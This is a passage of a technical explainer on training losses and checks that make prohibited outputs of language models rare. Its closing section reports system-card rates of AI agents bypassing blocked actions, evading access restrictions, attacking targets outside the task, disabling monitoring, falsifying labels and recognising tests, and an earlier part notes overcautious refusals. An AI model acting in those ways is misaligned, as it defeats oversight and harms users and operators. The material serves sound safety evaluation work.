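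An added likelihood loss, −α · log π(w), stays outside the sigmoid, so it doesn't fade as the margin grows. It can also lower the probability of violations that are missing from the data, because probabilities sum to one. If a safe answer reaches 99 per cent, all other outputs together have 1 per cent left. A single wording of a long answer never becomes that likely, so the effect depends on whether the model generalizes to other safe wordings. Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment supports adding this loss, but *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) constructs a case where the dataset lacks certain outputs and DPO extrapolates wrongly to them with or without it.

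*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) takes a milder approach with SquaredPO, a loss that changes the divergence tying the policy to the reference model. The likelihood of preferred answers still fell, but by less than under DPO, and the most extreme falls disappeared. Without any tuning, SquaredPO performed almost as well as DPO on benchmarks.

Identity preference optimization (IPO), Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' answer to the overfitting they found, replaces the sigmoid with a squared error:

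(log(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − log(π(l) / π_ref(l)) − 1/(2τ))²

Here τ plays the role of β. At τ = 0.1, the target for the difference is 5, so training should divide the relative odds of the rejected answer by e^5, or about 148. If the odds fall further, the loss pushes them back up. If two answers start out equally likely and the preference is unanimous, the best policy under this loss still gives the rejected answer 0.7 per cent of the time, whereas the best policy under DPO would never give it.

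IPO therefore doesn't prohibit the rejected response even in the limit. It sets the same target for every pair, and *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this strengthens the signal from weak preferences and dampens it for strong ones. Safety pairs are probably among the strong ones. In *Suan*'s comparison, IPO avoided excessive refusals and kept the model helpful but made it only marginally safer. IPO also doesn't prevent displacement, because, like DPO, it constrains only the difference between the two responses' log-likelihoods. Razin and colleagues also found falling likelihoods with IPO in their single-token tests.

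Xiao and colleagues' Cal-DPO (calibrated DPO) gives each output its own target. It adds to a DPO-style loss

(log(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − 1/(2β))² + (log(π(l) / π_ref(l)) + 1/(2β))²

At β = 0.1, this pulls the preferred output toward 148 times its reference probability and the rejected one toward 1/148. The first target isn't always attainable, since an output that starts at a probability of 0.5 can at most double, but the loss no longer improves when both outputs fall together. In Xiao and colleagues' test on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward of preferred answers kept rising, and the model did better on reasoning benchmarks than one trained with DPO. However, a violation that starts at a probability of 1 in 100 would stop falling at about 1 in 15,000, because the loss pulls it back up if it goes lower.

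Cal-DPO uses the fixed targets when only comparisons are available. In its general form, the target for each output is its true reward divided by β, so a developer can enter the reward of −1000. This corrects the reversal in the running example, as a reward model fitted to ratings does. At β = 0.1, the average target is −90.1 for the risky kind of output and 5 for the safe kind.

Xiao and colleagues' experiments with comparison data used rewards of ½ and −½, so they don't show whether training with a reward of −1000 would be stable. With that reward, the target for a violation would be −10,000, and the initial gradient with respect to the violation's log-probability would be 20,000, compared with at most 1 from the DPO-style term. Gradient clipping and Adam would then shrink the penalty, as they do in reinforcement learning.

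## Losses that label an output bad in itself

DPO can lower the probability of a violation only by comparing it with another output. Other losses need only the bad output and an absolute label such as "unsafe", so a developer can train the policy directly on a list of known violations. Safe RLHF's cost model also learns from such labels, but it only scores outputs.

The next table compares five of these losses. p is the bad output's current probability, and q is p divided by the output's probability under the reference model. The developer chooses the weight α, which can be used to represent severity, and β, which sets how quickly a loss flattens. KTO and BCO also use reference levels, z₀ and δ respectively. Each training step moves the model along −w · ∇ log p, and the third column gives w.

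| Loss | Formula for one bad output | Gradient weight w | As p approaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | α · log p | α | stays at α |
| Unlikelihood training | −α · log(1 − p) | α · p/(1 − p) | shrinks like p |
| Negative preference optimization (NPO) | (2α/β) · log(1 + q^β) | 2α · q^β/(1 + q^β) | shrinks like q^β |
| Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) | α · s, with s = σ(β · (log q − z₀)) | αβ · s(1 − s) | shrinks like q^β |
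| Binary classifier optimization (BCO) | −α · log(1 − s), with s = σ(β · log q − δ) | αβ · s | shrinks like q^β |

If the bad output has its own logit, as in the toy case from the first section, a training step lowers that logit in proportion to w(1 − p). All five losses keep falling as p approaches zero, so in theory each is lowest when the output has zero probability. They differ in how strongly they still lower the logit once the output is rare.

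### Gradient ascent and collapse

Training a model to imitate an output minimizes −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that output. Gradient ascent reverses the sign and minimizes log p. Researchers use it mainly for *machine unlearning*, which tries to remove the influence of particular examples from a trained model.

Gradient ascent pushes down a stored violation about equally hard whether its probability is 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion. In reinforcement learning, the expected push shrinks with the violation's probability, because the policy samples unlikely violations less often. The constant push of gradient ascent seems well suited to a prohibition, but it also keeps changing weights that all other outputs depend on.

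*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) measured the damage on TOFU, a benchmark with biographies of 200 invented authors. A model learns all the biographies, then has to forget some. The main measure, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the model with one retrained without the biographies to be forgotten. A value above 0.05 counts as meaningful forgetting.

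Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B-chat. When the task was to forget 1 per cent of the data, forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then fell drastically. When the task was to forget 5 or 10 per cent, forget quality never reached 0.05. In the 5 per cent task, the model's general performance soon dropped to zero and its output became gibberish. A trainer could stop early, but they found no pattern in when to stop.

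### Unlikelihood training

In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. When their model always chose the most likely next token, 43 per cent of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5 per cent in human text. They added the unlikelihood loss to ordinary training and applied it to tokens that had already appeared.

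Unlikelihood training lowers a bad token's logit in proportion to αp, whereas reinforcement learning lowers it on average in proportion to P · p(1 − p). If α = P, the two are almost equal for rare outputs but differ for common ones. At p = 0.99, unlikelihood training lowers the logit 100 times as strongly, so it still works when nearly every sampled answer is a violation and GRPO gets little signal.

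The developer has to apply the loss to individual tokens. A violation of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a total probability of about 1 in a million, which is too low for a loss on the whole output to have much effect. When applied to each token, the loss has the strongest effect on the tokens with the highest probability. Harmless commands may contain these tokens too, so the developer needs to label the specific tokens that make a command destructive.

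Welleck and colleagues' second version samples continuations from the model and penalizes repeated sequences in them. Fewer than 1,500 updates substantially reduced repetition, and human evaluators preferred the resulting text to text from popular sampling methods. Both versions also used the ordinary imitation loss, so the model never trained on bad tokens alone.

### Negative preference optimization

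Zhang and colleagues' remedy for collapse, NPO, is the DPO loss without the preferred output. NPO starts with the same gradient as gradient ascent, because q = 1 gives w = α, but its push against the output weakens as the output becomes less likely than under the reference model. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes NPO as a stabilized form of gradient ascent.

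Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while under NPO the distance grows only with the logarithm of that number. The theorem assumes that the examples have little in common, which keeps their updates from interfering.

The push also fades sooner for longer outputs, because q compares the probabilities of the whole output. Suppose β = 0.1. If training has made a one-token violation ten times less likely, the weight w is still 0.89α. If training has made every token of a 50-token violation ten times less likely, q is 10^−50 and w is only 0.00002α. That exact wording is then practically impossible, but the example has almost no further effect on training, even if other wordings of the same violation remain likely.

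On TOFU, only NPO and its variants achieved meaningful forgetting of 5 per cent of the data. At 10 per cent, only NPO with a retain loss did so while largely preserving the model's general performance. The retain loss trains the model to keep giving the right answers about the authors it should remember. Raising its weight to as much as 2 also improved forgetting. With weights of 5 and 12, the method could forget 50 and 90 per cent of the data.

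The resulting models gave fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors. Models trained to answer "I don't know" instead, either by imitation or with DPO, tended to give this answer to common-knowledge questions too. Training a model to give a specific replacement can therefore cause excessive refusal, while a loss that only penalizes the bad output leaves the replacement to the model's existing tendencies. A wrong answer is good enough when the goal is to forget a biography, but a coding assistant might replace one destructive command with another.

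Unlearning also has a different goal from prohibition. The unlearned model should behave as if it had never seen the data, and such a model would still give the forgotten answers some probability. Zhang and colleagues prefer a moderate, stable distance from the original model to a very large one. Their results are good evidence that NPO is stable, but they don't show that it makes an output extremely rare.

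### KTO and BCO

KTO and BCO learn from both good and bad outputs, which don't have to answer the same prompts. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases its loss function on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. KTO's reference point, z₀, estimates how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The loss for good outputs is the mirror image of the loss for bad ones, with its own weight.

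KTO pushes hardest against a bad output when log q equals z₀, and the push weakens as log q moves away from z₀ in either direction. It is therefore weaker for a violation that has become much more likely than it was under the reference model. With z₀ = 0, a thousandfold rise in the violation's probability reduces the push to 12 per cent of its maximum at β = 0.5, and to 89 per cent at β = 0.1. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage because examples that conflict strongly with the model's probabilities may be mislabeled. They acknowledge that KTO can also ignore examples it needs, and for a prohibition the worst examples to ignore are violations that have become more common.

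BCO (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024, *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*) avoids this problem. It treats β · log q as the output of a classifier that predicts whether people would give an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The push on a bad output stays near its maximum when the output becomes likely and fades as it becomes rare. Without δ, the loss for bad outputs is the NPO loss times a constant.

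The connection with DPO is simple. If a good and a bad output have implicit rewards a and b, their combined classifier loss without δ is the logarithm of

(1 + e^−a)(1 + e^b) = 1 + e^(b − a) + e^−a + e^b

The DPO loss for the pair is the logarithm of only the first two terms, 1 + e^(b − a), so the classifier loss is always larger. Jung and colleagues reduce the gap by setting δ halfway between the average implicit rewards of good and bad outputs.

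This choice makes the label partly relative again. If the implicit rewards of all outputs fall by the same amount, δ falls with them and the loss doesn't change, so the label only places bad outputs below a midpoint that moves with the rewards.

BCO also weights each bad output by the estimated odds that its prompt came from the thumbs-up data. This corrects for differences between the prompts in the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, such as when most of the praise is for writing and most of the complaints are about coding. For a prohibition, the weighting is counterproductive because it reduces the penalty per bad answer most on the kinds of prompt where the model misbehaves most often. If one kind of prompt has 99 thumbs-down answers for every thumbs-up, each bad answer gets a weight of about 0.01. A developer could leave this correction out for safety labels.

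Experiments comparing these losses with DPO have produced mixed results. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models with 1 to 30 billion parameters and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the answers used for imitation training. After imitation training, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without it, KTO was significantly better for the Llama models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, but the two methods did not differ significantly for the Pythia models. A separate 7-billion-parameter model solved 53.5 per cent of a set of grade-school math problems after KTO and 40.0 per cent after DPO. It still solved 50.0 per cent when KTO training used only one output from each pair.

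Jung and colleagues, by contrast, found that on one dataset of helpful and harmless answers, KTO improved on imitation training only about half as much as DPO did. BCO with the shift δ did about as well as DPO, and better in two of four combinations of model and dataset. Jung and colleagues used the same settings for all experiments, but KTO usually needs a learning rate two to ten times as high as DPO's. This may explain part of the disagreement, although Ethayarajh and colleagues also used DPO's learning rate for KTO in their main comparison.

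### How much one bad label has to count

In the running example, safe answers and harmless risky answers are both good, and only the one risky answer in a hundred that does damage is bad. Suppose that a developer trains on equal numbers of safe and risky answers with KTO, and that the policy can't tell which risky answers will do damage. If good and bad labels have equal weights, the upward push on the risky kind is proportional to

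0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98

compared with 1 for the safe kind. A policy that starts with half safe and half risky answers would settle at about 49.5 per cent risky. The labels leave out convenience, so they don't reverse the preference as comparisons do, but they barely discourage the risk.

If each bad label has α times the weight of a good one, the push on the risky kind of answer is proportional to 0.99 − 0.01α, which is negative only when α exceeds 99. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good outputs between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. With 199 good answers for every bad one, α is then between 133 and 199, so this rule for balancing the data happens to make the push negative. The weight has its full effect only if gradient clipping and the optimizer don't reduce it. At their batch size of 32, only about 15 per cent of batches would contain a bad answer.

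For tasks such as preventing toxic language, they suggest that giving bad outputs more total weight than good ones may work better. They didn't test this on toxicity, but halving the weight of good outputs in balanced data lowered accuracy from 52.6 to 30.5 per cent on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and from 53.5 to 47.0 per cent on the math problems. Increasing the weight of bad outputs to correct for their rarity may be harmless, but increasing it further can reduce accuracy.

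### Stable losses stop pushing

The next table shows how much the fading slows training in the toy case. The bad output starts at a probability of 1 in 100 in both the policy and the reference model, α is 1, and z₀ and δ are zero. Each step lowers the output's logit by w(1 − p).

| Loss | Steps to 1 in 10,000 | Steps to 1 in a million | Steps to 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 5 | 9 | 14 |
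| NPO, β = 0.1 | 5 | 12 | 22 |
| BCO, β = 0.1 | 100 | 240 | 440 |
| KTO, β = 0.1 | 190 | 400 | 650 |
| NPO, β = 1 | 50 | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| Unlikelihood training | 9,900 | 1 million | 100 million |

For a short output, the choice of β matters more than the choice among the last three losses in the first table. NPO with β = 0.1 is almost as fast as gradient ascent, but with β = 1, each hundredfold reduction in the output's probability takes 100 times as many steps as the one before. BCO and KTO start more slowly because their gradients contain an extra factor of β, which a higher learning rate can offset.

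Training on other data may also make the bad output more likely again. Suppose it raises the output's logit by 0.001 per step. Gradient ascent overcomes this at any p. Unlikelihood training with α = 1 balances it when p = 0.001, and NPO with β = 1 when p is about 1 in 200,000. The probability stops falling at those points, even though both losses are lowest at p = 0.

A larger penalty weight lowers this level. With α = 1000, it falls to 1 in a million for unlikelihood training and to about 1 in 200 million for NPO. For NPO, KTO and BCO, multiplying α by 1000 lets the probability fall by a further factor of about 1000^(1/β) before the push becomes equally weak. At β = 0.1 this factor is 10^30, so the fading push hardly limits how rare a one-token violation can become. But α works only relative to the other terms in the loss, so if every example is bad and has the same α, Adam cancels it.

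Ethayarajh and colleagues removed the saturation from KTO by replacing its sigmoid with a straight line. Bad outputs then got the constant downward push of gradient ascent, and good outputs got a constant upward push. Accuracy on BBH fell from 52.6 to 6.1 per cent, even though half the outputs in the data were good. Accuracy on the math problems fell from 53.5 to 42.0 per cent, still slightly above DPO's 40.0.

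Gradient ascent on TOFU and this variant of KTO both kept lowering the probability of unwanted outputs just as strongly after those outputs became rare, and both failed. A developer therefore has to choose between a loss that trains stably and one that keeps pushing the probability of a violation toward zero. Even when an output is labeled bad in itself, how rare it becomes depends on the loss, its settings and the rest of the training data.

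### Learning only from mistakes

Reinforcement learning can also train a model on bad outputs alone. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), Zhu, Xia and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 1,024 mathematics problems per batch, discarded the correct ones and trained on the wrong ones with a reward of −1. They had to turn normalization off because, with identical rewards, it would have made every advantage zero.

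The next table gives the share of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in a single attempt and the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts. MATH is a collection of competition problems, and AIME 2025 is a harder set.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
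| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both, correct answers at a weight of 0.1 | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Training only on wrong answers did nearly as well as PPO and GRPO on single attempts and preserved more variety. In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, penalizing a token moves its probability mostly to tokens that are already likely, as in the squeezing effect. The untrained model solved 63 per cent of the MATH problems on the first attempt, so much of this probability went to correct solutions.

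The expected push on a wrong token is proportional to p(1 − p), so it is weak for tokens that the model is nearly certain of. Zhu and colleagues argue that this protects basic knowledge such as grammar. The push also stops once the model no longer makes a mistake, which they say guards against overfitting. Unlikelihood training lacks the factor 1 − p, so it does not protect basic knowledge in this way.

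Although this push fades, performance still declined noticeably after hundreds of steps of training on wrong answers alone, but not when correct answers were included at a tenth of the weight. This suggests that a heavy penalty is safer when combined with a small reward for good answers. The experiments used only Qwen models, which are strong at mathematics, and didn't test safety.

### Safety labels on preference pairs

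Preference losses can use absolute labels too. *BSO* starts from the reward r − C · s, where r measures helpfulness, s is 1 for an unsafe output and 0 for a safe one, and C is the safety penalty. Under the usual objective with a KL penalty of weight β, the safety penalty multiplies the best policy's odds of a safe output against an unsafe one by e^(C/β). At β = 0.1, even a safety penalty of 5 gives a factor of about 5 × 10^21.

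SafeDPO applies such a penalty in two ways. If the more helpful output in a pair is unsafe and the other is safe, SafeDPO swaps them, so that the safe one becomes the preferred output. For every pair with a safe preferred output and an unsafe rejected one, it then uses the loss

−log σ(d − C)

where d is DPO's margin. Swapping has the same effect on the order as any penalty larger than the difference in helpfulness, but it puts no large number into the loss. The constant C acts as a required margin, as in reward modeling, so the pair's gradient weight still can't exceed 1.

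*BSO* derives SafeDPO's loss as a special case of a larger family. Its own training method also swaps pairs, and it drops those in which both outputs are unsafe. *BSO* argues that the order of two unsafe outputs is uninformative because the best policy gives both almost no probability. Dropping these pairs also avoids rewarding the better of two violations, but it discards the information that both are bad. If every pair for a prompt consists of two violations, the model learns nothing from that prompt, whereas NPO or KTO could lower the probability of both.

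The preferred version of BSO also removes SafeDPO's limit on the gradient weight. A pair's weight is

(R^(1 + λ) + R^−λ) / 4

with R = e^(C − d) for a safe output preferred to an unsafe one, and R = e^−d for two safe outputs. At R = 1 the weight is 0.5, as in DPO. The constant λ controls how fast the weight grows when R is large.

The experiments used about 27,000 training pairs and two models, with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. Automatic scoring models rated BSO's answers as more helpful and more harmless than those from imitation training, Safe RLHF, SafeDPO and SACPO, another safety method. A separate AI judge gave the same result for the larger model. The paper doesn't report how often the models refused harmless requests.

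*BSO* also tested C values of 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 45 and 50 for the penalty on the smaller model, with λ fixed at 0.2. With a small C, the model stayed helpful but became only slightly safer. The best balance came at C = 30, where the model was slightly more harmless than with SafeDPO. Results got worse from C = 40. *BSO* attributes this to the safety margin overwhelming the helpfulness signal, which makes the model overly cautious without making it any more harmless. When C was fixed at 30 and λ varied, the best result came at λ = 0.2, and both helpfulness and harmlessness dropped sharply from λ = 0.6.

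A numerical failure could also explain these results. Before training, d is zero, so a pair with a safe and an unsafe output has a weight of about e^(C(1 + λ))/4. With λ = 0.2, this is about 100 at C = 5, 10^15 at C = 30 and 2 × 10^20 at C = 40. The trainer limited the gradient norm to 10, so such weights can't take effect at full size. Calculating that norm involves squaring the gradient, and the square of 2 × 10^20 exceeds the largest number ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can hold, about 3 × 10^38.

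The two sweeps deteriorated at C = 40 with λ = 0.2 and at C = 30 with λ = 0.6, and the exponent C(1 + λ) is 48 at both points. This suggests that the size of the weights, rather than too much emphasis on safety, may have caused the decline, but the experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations. The best value of 30 therefore applies to this loss and this small model, and is weak evidence of how large a penalty other losses can use.

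## Checking whether the prohibition survived training

A developer can often find out why a penalty fails by recording what happens to violations at each step of training. *BSO*'s penalty sweep left that question open. The trainer already computes most of the necessary numbers, so logging them adds little overhead.

### What to log for violating samples

If one sample in 1,000 is a violation, it is almost invisible in a batch average, so the developer should log violations separately from ordinary samples. The table lists five quantities and, for each, the reading that shows the penalty has shrunk.

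| Quantity | Reading that shows lost size | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reward just before normalization | The same value, such as −5, for every violation | Reward clipping or a flattening curve |
| Advantage after normalization | Never below −2.65 in groups of eight, whatever the penalty | Division by the group's standard deviation |
| Share of violations in silent groups | High | Every answer in the group is a violation |
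| Share of the violation's tokens outside the clipping range | Near 100 per cent by the last step on a batch | Ratio clipping |
| Gradient norm before clipping | Far above the cap in batches with a violation | Gradient clipping, which removes the excess |

The developer needs the average advantage of all risky answers, such as all deletions without asking first, as well as that of the violations, which can be misleading alone. In the running example under GRPO, violations get about −2.65, but risky answers as a whole average +0.95. With centering alone, the average for risky answers should be −4.76, and it takes about 110 groups of eight, with four or five violations among them, to distinguish it clearly from zero despite the noise.

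A violation with a positive advantage is another warning sign, because training is then reinforcing it.

The overall share of silent groups is hard to interpret because it is the same at violation rates of 1 and 99 per cent. The developer should count only the groups in which every answer violates the prohibition, using the safety term alone if the reward also includes helpfulness.

If any token is outside the clipping range on the first gradient step of a batch, the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model are probably computing different probabilities for the same token.

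The gradient norm before clipping is most informative when the developer compares batches with and without violations. If the norms are similar, an earlier step shrank the penalty. If the norm is far higher in batches with a violation, the penalty was still large when it reached gradient clipping. Adam rescales the gradient after clipping, so the developer also needs the norm of the actual weight update.

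A developer can run a quick check on a saved batch, without any training, by multiplying the penalty by ten and recomputing each quantity in order. The first quantity that doesn't grow roughly tenfold shows which step discards the penalty's size. This check can't reveal the effect of ratio clipping, which normally begins only after the first gradient step.

### Multiplying the penalty by 10 and by 100

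The log shows where the penalty shrinks but not whether this changes the model's behavior. To test that, the developer can do three short training runs from the same starting model and on the same prompts, using the original penalty, 10 times that penalty and 100 times that penalty. If the violation rate is the same in all three runs, the size of the penalty is probably not affecting what the model learns.

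For groups of four safe and four risky answers, the average advantage of a risky answer would be:

| Treatment of the rewards | Penalty 1,000 | Penalty 10,000 | Penalty 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centering alone | −4.76 | −49.8 | −500 |
| Floor at −5, then centering | +0.22 | +0.22 | +0.22 |
| Division by the group's standard deviation | +0.95 | +0.95 | +0.95 |

A similar test on Wang's household agents went in the other direction. Reducing the coefficient of a small reward from 0.1 to 0.01 still led to the same collapse.

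If the trainer normalizes each reward separately, the developer should multiply the weight applied afterward, not the raw cost.

Each run also needs enough test samples. In 3,000 samples, violation rates of 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent produce about 30 and 15 violations, which is roughly the smallest difference the comparison can establish. If violations are much rarer, the developer can compare rates of risky answers instead. Repeating each run with a different random seed shows how much the rates vary by chance.

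An unchanged rate can have other explanations:

- The policy may produce no violations on the training prompts, which leaves no penalty to multiply. The number of violations in the log will show this.
- The detector may miss the violations that remain. The developer can check by running the training detector on violations that people found in the test.
- The original penalty may already have been large enough. If the model can recognize violations from their text, the sign of the penalty is often sufficient.
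- The test prompts may differ so much from the training prompts that what the model learned doesn't carry over.
- The pipeline may preserve size only up to a limit below 1,000.

To test for such a limit, the developer can also divide the penalty by 10 and by 100, because the penalty's size can matter even when increasing it has almost no effect. With a reward floor of −100, for example, penalties of 100, 1,000 and 100,000 all have nearly the same effect, and training favors the safe answer. A penalty of 10 would make training favor the risky answer.

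The violation rate can also fall because the model refuses every request or produces gibberish. The developer should therefore measure refusals of harmless requests and ordinary task performance in the same runs.

### What a sample without violations shows

After training, the simplest check is to sample many answers and count the violations. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent samples is

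(1 − p)^n

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent, which is approximately 3/n.

| Samples with no violation | Upper bound on the rate | Violations per million requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

In the running example, finding no violations in 3,000 answers doesn't rule out a violation rate of 0.1 per cent. Only one risky answer in a hundred is a violation, so a policy with that rate would give a risky answer one time in ten. Counting risky answers is a better test. If none of the 3,000 is risky, the upper bound on the violation rate falls to about 1 in 100,000, provided the estimate of one in a hundred is right.

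The bound assumes that the detector catches every violation. If the detector misses 45 per cent of violations, as Meta's safety threshold for Llama 2 did on its test set, the bound for 3,000 samples rises from 0.1 to about 0.18 per cent.

The result also applies only to the distribution of prompts tested. One hundred answers to each of 30 prompts can bound the average violation rate on those 30 prompts, but they provide little evidence about others. The rate may be higher in long conversations, with unusual system prompts, under deliberate attack or at a different sampling temperature.

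### Forecasting violations too rare to sample

A language model assigns a probability to any text, so a developer can measure how likely a specific violation is without waiting for it to appear. The developer supplies the prompt and the forbidden text, reads the probability of each token in the forbidden text given everything before it, and multiplies these probabilities. This takes a single pass through the model, even if the violation's probability is one in a trillion.

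Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to predict what will happen when a model receives far more queries than the developer tested. They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behavior its *elicitation probability*, p. Most of the danger often comes from the few queries with the highest values, so they extrapolate from those:

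1. Compute p for every test query and convert it to the score −log(−log p).
2. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

The straight line means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose a coding assistant's probability of giving a certain destructive command is 10^−6 for the worst query in 100 and 10^−4 for the worst in 1,000, so the exponent shrinks by a third. If the trend continues, the probability will be about 0.2 per cent for the worst query in 10,000 and about 1.7 per cent for the worst in 100,000.

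Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They used two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

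Underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. The tail method underestimated it in 34 per cent of cases, and the simpler method in 72 per cent.

The total risk can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. For instance, if each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a violation, the chance of at least one violation is 63 per cent.

The forecasts depend on just ten observations, and Jones and colleagues tested them only up to three orders of magnitude beyond the evaluation set. The researchers also assumed that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, but attackers who adapt to the model would violate that assumption.

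Scoring a fixed text also misses every other wording of the same violation. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled many answers to each query and searched them for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts of whether the highest probability would exceed one half were right in 75 per cent of cases. Sampling needs far more computation than scoring a fixed text, however.

DPO and the losses for single bad outputs can make a violation in the training data extremely improbable while other wordings remain likely. A developer checking a prohibition should therefore score violations that were not in the training data, including paraphrases.

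Other researchers try to estimate the probability of a rare output over all possible inputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies cases where a small model's most likely next token is a given target for between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. The method starts with a set of the model's internal activations, keeps those closest to producing the target, generates new ones near them and repeats. If a tenth of the set passes each of seven stages, the estimated probability is 10^−7.

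The best estimator depends on how much underestimates matter relative to overestimates. When the two counted about equally, Parulekar and Liu's method beat the strongest alternative in one-layer and four-layer models and roughly matched it in a two-layer model. The alternative could do better when underestimates counted much more, because it tended to overestimate.

Methods that search for triggering inputs often find none and then return an estimate of zero. They did well in an earlier comparison, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), but Parulekar and Liu point out that the comparison adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know. All these results are for single tokens in very small models, so they don't yet provide a practical test for a coding assistant.

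### Why an accurate reward model is not enough

Some of these checks remain necessary even when the reward model has a low average error. Lukas, in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, summarizes mathematical results that show why. The results concern when a low average error in the learned reward guarantees low *regret*, which is how far a policy's true reward falls short of the best possible.

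If the training data give every possible output some probability, a small enough average error in the reward model guarantees that training against it won't produce a very bad policy. But how small the error must be depends on the probability of the rarest output, and a language model has so many possible outputs that the requirement is practically impossible to meet. For any fixed error, many realistic datasets allow a reward model that looks accurate on average and still leads to a very bad policy.

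An output contributes to the average error only in proportion to how often it appears. Suppose one sample in a million is a violation with a true reward of −1000. If the reward model scores all other answers correctly and equally, but scores the violation 1 point above them, the average error rises by only about 0.001. Lukas gives the example of a harmful answer in which a cat emoji replaces every space. Such answers would be so rare in the training data that the reward model could score them highly without noticeably increasing its error.

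The KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. Lukas reports a theorem that a policy trained by RLHF with Bradley–Terry comparisons and a KL penalty can still have high regret if the reference model gives bad answers a low enough probability. In the example above, with β = 0.05, the best policy multiplies the violation's odds by e^20, or about 485 million. A violation with an initial probability of one in a million would then make up about 99.8 per cent of the answers.

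These worst-case results show that a harmful reward model can exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. A policy may also never sample the output that the reward model overrates. Lukas describes the results as weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use. They are a good reason to check a prohibition by testing the trained policy's own outputs, preferably with a different detector from the one used in training.

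### Violation rates in system cards

Developers now publish how often their models do some of the things they are trained to avoid. The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Behavior | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Serious misconduct in simulated internal coding tasks | 0.063% | 0.135% |
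| Retrying or bypassing an action that an automatic reviewer had blocked | 0% | 5% |
| Looking for a way around a warning or access restriction | 19% | 64% |
| Attacking a planted target outside the assigned task | 0% | 55.4% |
| Unintended outcomes in workplace software, with rules on when to ask the user | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| Falsifying data labels in a test by Apollo Research | 0.17% | 36% |

OpenAI designed several of these tests to provoke failures, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. The coding figures come closest to ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own employees, had each model produce the next turn with simulated tools, and used another model to flag misconduct. Astra received 34 flags for "serious" misconduct, which includes deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. Sol received 73, and the difference is too large to be plausibly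 due to chance. Neither received a flag at the highest level of severity, which puts an upper bound of about 1 in 18,000 on the rate of those flags for this set of tasks.

OpenAI warns that finding no attacks on the planted target doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary, because the test covered only two planted services in unusually difficult hacking challenges.

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which the card also reports, supports this caution. The institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 samples, or 12 per cent. When they ruled out internet use more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500, so a small change in the prompt cut the violation rate by a factor of 30.

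Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Astra's written reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation in 9.6 per cent of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. In Apollo's tests, the figure reached 50.6 per cent at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehavior weren't substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

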